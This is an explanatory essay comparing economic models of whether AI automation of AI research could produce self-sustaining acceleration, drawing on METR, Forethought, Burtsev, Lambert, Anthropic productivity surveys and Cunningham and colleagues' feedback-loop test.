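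With Lifland's parameters, *m* is greater than *β* in 38% of the simulations. Some of the others still reach superintelligence quickly. In 43% of all his simulations, superintelligence arrives within three years of the automated coder. He raised that figure to 60% after considering factors outside the model, such as AI's help with making chips.

The value of *m* is mostly guesswork. The model assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, has 3.7 times the median researcher's judgement. It extends this pattern to AI, with some allowance for an eventual limit. Without that limit, an AI nine standard deviations above the median would have about 45 times the median researcher's judgement (3.7^(9/3.1)). Surveys of researchers can't show whether the pattern continues that far beyond any living person.

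### A simpler model without research judgement

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduces the 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model to 8. It has no separate term for judgement, because it treats the early forms of research judgement as continuous with the planning that coding already requires. Software improves at the rate

d*S*/d*t* = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^*α* × *C*^*ζ* × *S*^(1 − *β*)

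In this equation, *L* is human labour, *C* is compute and *f* is the share of AI R&D tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so each of those gets 1/(1 − *f*) times as much labour, which is the maximum speedup under Amdahl's law. METR assumes that *f* was between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, which would mean AI made research labour 1.33 to 2 times as productive. As effective compute grows, *f* follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 1 but never reaches it.

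Because *α* is low, a large increase in labour speeds up progress only slightly. Values near the middle of METR's ranges are *α* = 0.2 and *ζ* = 0.7. If compute stays the same, automating half of all tasks makes software improve 2^0.2 = 1.15 times as fast, and automating 99% makes it improve 100^0.2 = 2.5 times as fast. METR expects compute to grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029. One year of that growth makes software improve 2.6^0.7 = 1.95 times as fast, the same speedup as automating about 96% of the tasks.

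The model's median simulation still has AI able to do 99% of AI R&D by late 2032, and most simulations have research output 300 to 3,000 times as high by 2035. These results come from several years of combined growth in compute, labour and automation. The model can't produce a runaway driven by judgement, because METR deliberately left out full automation and any separate effect of superhuman judgement. It therefore suggests that AI could become extremely powerful without a runaway, as long as companies can keep buying many more chips.

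### After full automation

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts from the point where AI does all the work of AI R&D, which METR's model never reaches. It considers whether progress would keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips.

The test compares how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. If software has improved faster, each doubling of effort has more than doubled software quality, and an AI workforce that becomes twice as productive would then more than double its own productivity again. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, and concludes that this is probably faster than the growth in research effort. If so, feedback would overcome diminishing returns.

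Kokotajlo and Lifland use a similar measure, *r*, the number of times the value of AI's research labour doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, and their median estimate is 4. Tom Davidson, who builds economic models of AI progress, estimated 2 in 2022 and later 1.2, while two writers for Epoch AI put it near or below 1 after accounting for experiments and data. Part of the disagreement is about how to count new abilities. Efficiency measures show how little compute a new method needs to match an old result, but Kokotajlo and Lifland also want to count results that the old method could hardly have reached with any amount of compute.

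These estimates assume that AI has replaced researchers as well as coders. Applying them to a company that has automated only its coding would mean treating human judgement as if it were automated too, even though the number of people doesn't double when the software improves.

Even with full automation, companies would have to wait for experiments and training runs. Forethought thinks these delays would slow an intelligence explosion but probably not prevent one, because more efficient algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments and training need. This only helps if companies use some of each gain to shrink or speed up their experiments. At present they often use gains to train larger models.

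### Speed and feedback are different

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates how fast AI improves from whether its improvements reinforce themselves. His stability condition uses a "reproduction number":

*R* = *χa*/*σ*

The gain *a* is how much a small improvement in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research. The fraction *χ* is how much of that gain survives review, testing and training to reach the next system. The last term, *σ*, is how quickly further progress gets harder. The effect of a small improvement grows from one generation of AI to the next if *R* is above 1 and fades if *R* is below 1. *R* can be below 1 even while progress looks impressive, as can the feedback gain *k* of a self-compiling compiler.

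The formula doesn't include the basic speed of research. A company that doubles its staff and chips may improve its models twice as fast without changing *R*, and *R* can pass 1 while progress is still slow. Whether benchmark scores are rising steeply therefore doesn't show whether self-amplification has begun.

The time needed to produce a new model also limits the acceleration. However fast the research gets, a small improvement can't grow faster than ln *R*/*τ*, where *τ* is the delay before the improvement leads to better research. With *R* = 1.5 and a delay of six months, the limit is 0.81 a year, so the improvement takes at least ten months to double. Faster coding would raise this limit only by shortening the delay, much of which may be training time.

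Self-amplification can also end. In Burtsev's main example, *σ* = 2/(1 − *x*), where *x* is the fraction of the way to the current approach's limit. If *χa* stays at 3, *R* falls from 1.5 at the start to 1 a third of the way there. Self-amplification stops after that, though a new approach could move the limit.

Companies also learn from one another. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.6 on their own, and each also passes gains worth 0.5 to the other. Together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, so the industry could amplify its improvements even if neither company could alone.

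Nathan Lambert's essay *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026) focuses on loss between generations of AI models. Lambert, an AI researcher, accepts that coding assistants have made many hard engineering problems approachable, but he expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. He sets three conditions for recursive self-improvement: models keep producing further models, each generation brings larger gains than the last, and the loop runs without losing efficiency. He thinks friction will keep these conditions from being met, and that adding agents and compute brings more loss and repetition.

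The diminishing returns in the AI Futures Model support his point about adding more agents, but his third condition is too strict. If *a* is three times *σ* and 60% of each gain is lost on the way to the next model, *R* is still 1.2. Friction prevents self-amplification only if it is large compared with the gain, so supporting his argument requires measuring both.

### What Anthropic has measured

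The best public figures on coding come from Anthropic. Its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their value. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that, on projects they would have done anyway, they produced about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI.

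By Amdahl's law, making coding alone 8 times as fast would raise total output fourfold only if coding had taken up 86% of the work. That share seems high for research teams, so Claude may have also helped with other tasks, or the respondents may have overestimated their gains. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

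Some of the extra code also goes into work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they don't mean that Anthropic's research advanced by four years, because without Claude the company would have left most of the problems alone.

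By September 2026, Anthropic had still found no sustained twofold acceleration caused by AI. This is compatible with much larger gains for individual employees, because in METR's model software progress speeds up much less than labour productivity rises. With *α* = 0.2 and the same compute, making labour 4 times as productive speeds up software progress by a factor of 4^0.2 = 1.32, and making it 8 times as productive by a factor of 1.52.

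### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, combined such figures into a test of whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips. They multiply three quantities, each of which measures how strongly one thing responds to another:

(algorithmic efficiency's response to research effort) × (research effort's response to AI capability) × (AI capability's response to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

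They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They set the first response at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. They set the third at 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The loop then sustains itself if each point raises the productivity of AI R&D by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

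Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that each point has added only about 9% since coding agents appeared. Doubling algorithmic efficiency would therefore make research about 1.5 times as productive, but it would have to make research twice as productive for the feedback to run away. The product of the three responses is about 0.6. Feedback of that strength would eventually make other gains about two and a half times as large on a logarithmic scale, by the formula for the compiler, 1/(1 − 0.6).

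The calculation is rough, and small changes in the inputs can reverse the result. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that algorithmic efficiency across the whole development process grows tenfold a year. With that figure and the other inputs unchanged, the first response is ln 10/ln 3 = 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the estimated 9% would be enough. The threshold could also be higher than calculated. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has been growing fivefold a year instead of threefold, the threshold rises to about 23%.

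The 9% may also be rising. Cunningham and colleagues say there is ample evidence that the return from each point has increased recently, so the loop could become self-sustaining later even if it isn't now. But engineers' reports mostly measure how much AI helps with tasks, which may be a poor guide to research productivity once the work left is choosing experiments and waiting for chips.

They also expect temporary "growth spurts", because AI will improve some algorithms more than others. Suppose a system needs two processes whose computing costs add up, so that its total efficiency *A* follows

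1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

If the two start out equal and AI makes the second 100 times as efficient, *A* rises by a factor of only 1.98. This is Amdahl's law applied to the algorithms instead of the researchers' time. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and smaller gains in designing new architectures. An AI that is mainly a good coder would fit that pattern, rapidly improving some parts of the system until the others limit overall progress.

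The most useful missing measurement is how well coding labour can replace experimental compute. By one estimate, about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs, so a small saving per experiment could free many chips. An attempt to measure the trade-off from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute was inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each, perhaps using AI agents for the extra labour to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.
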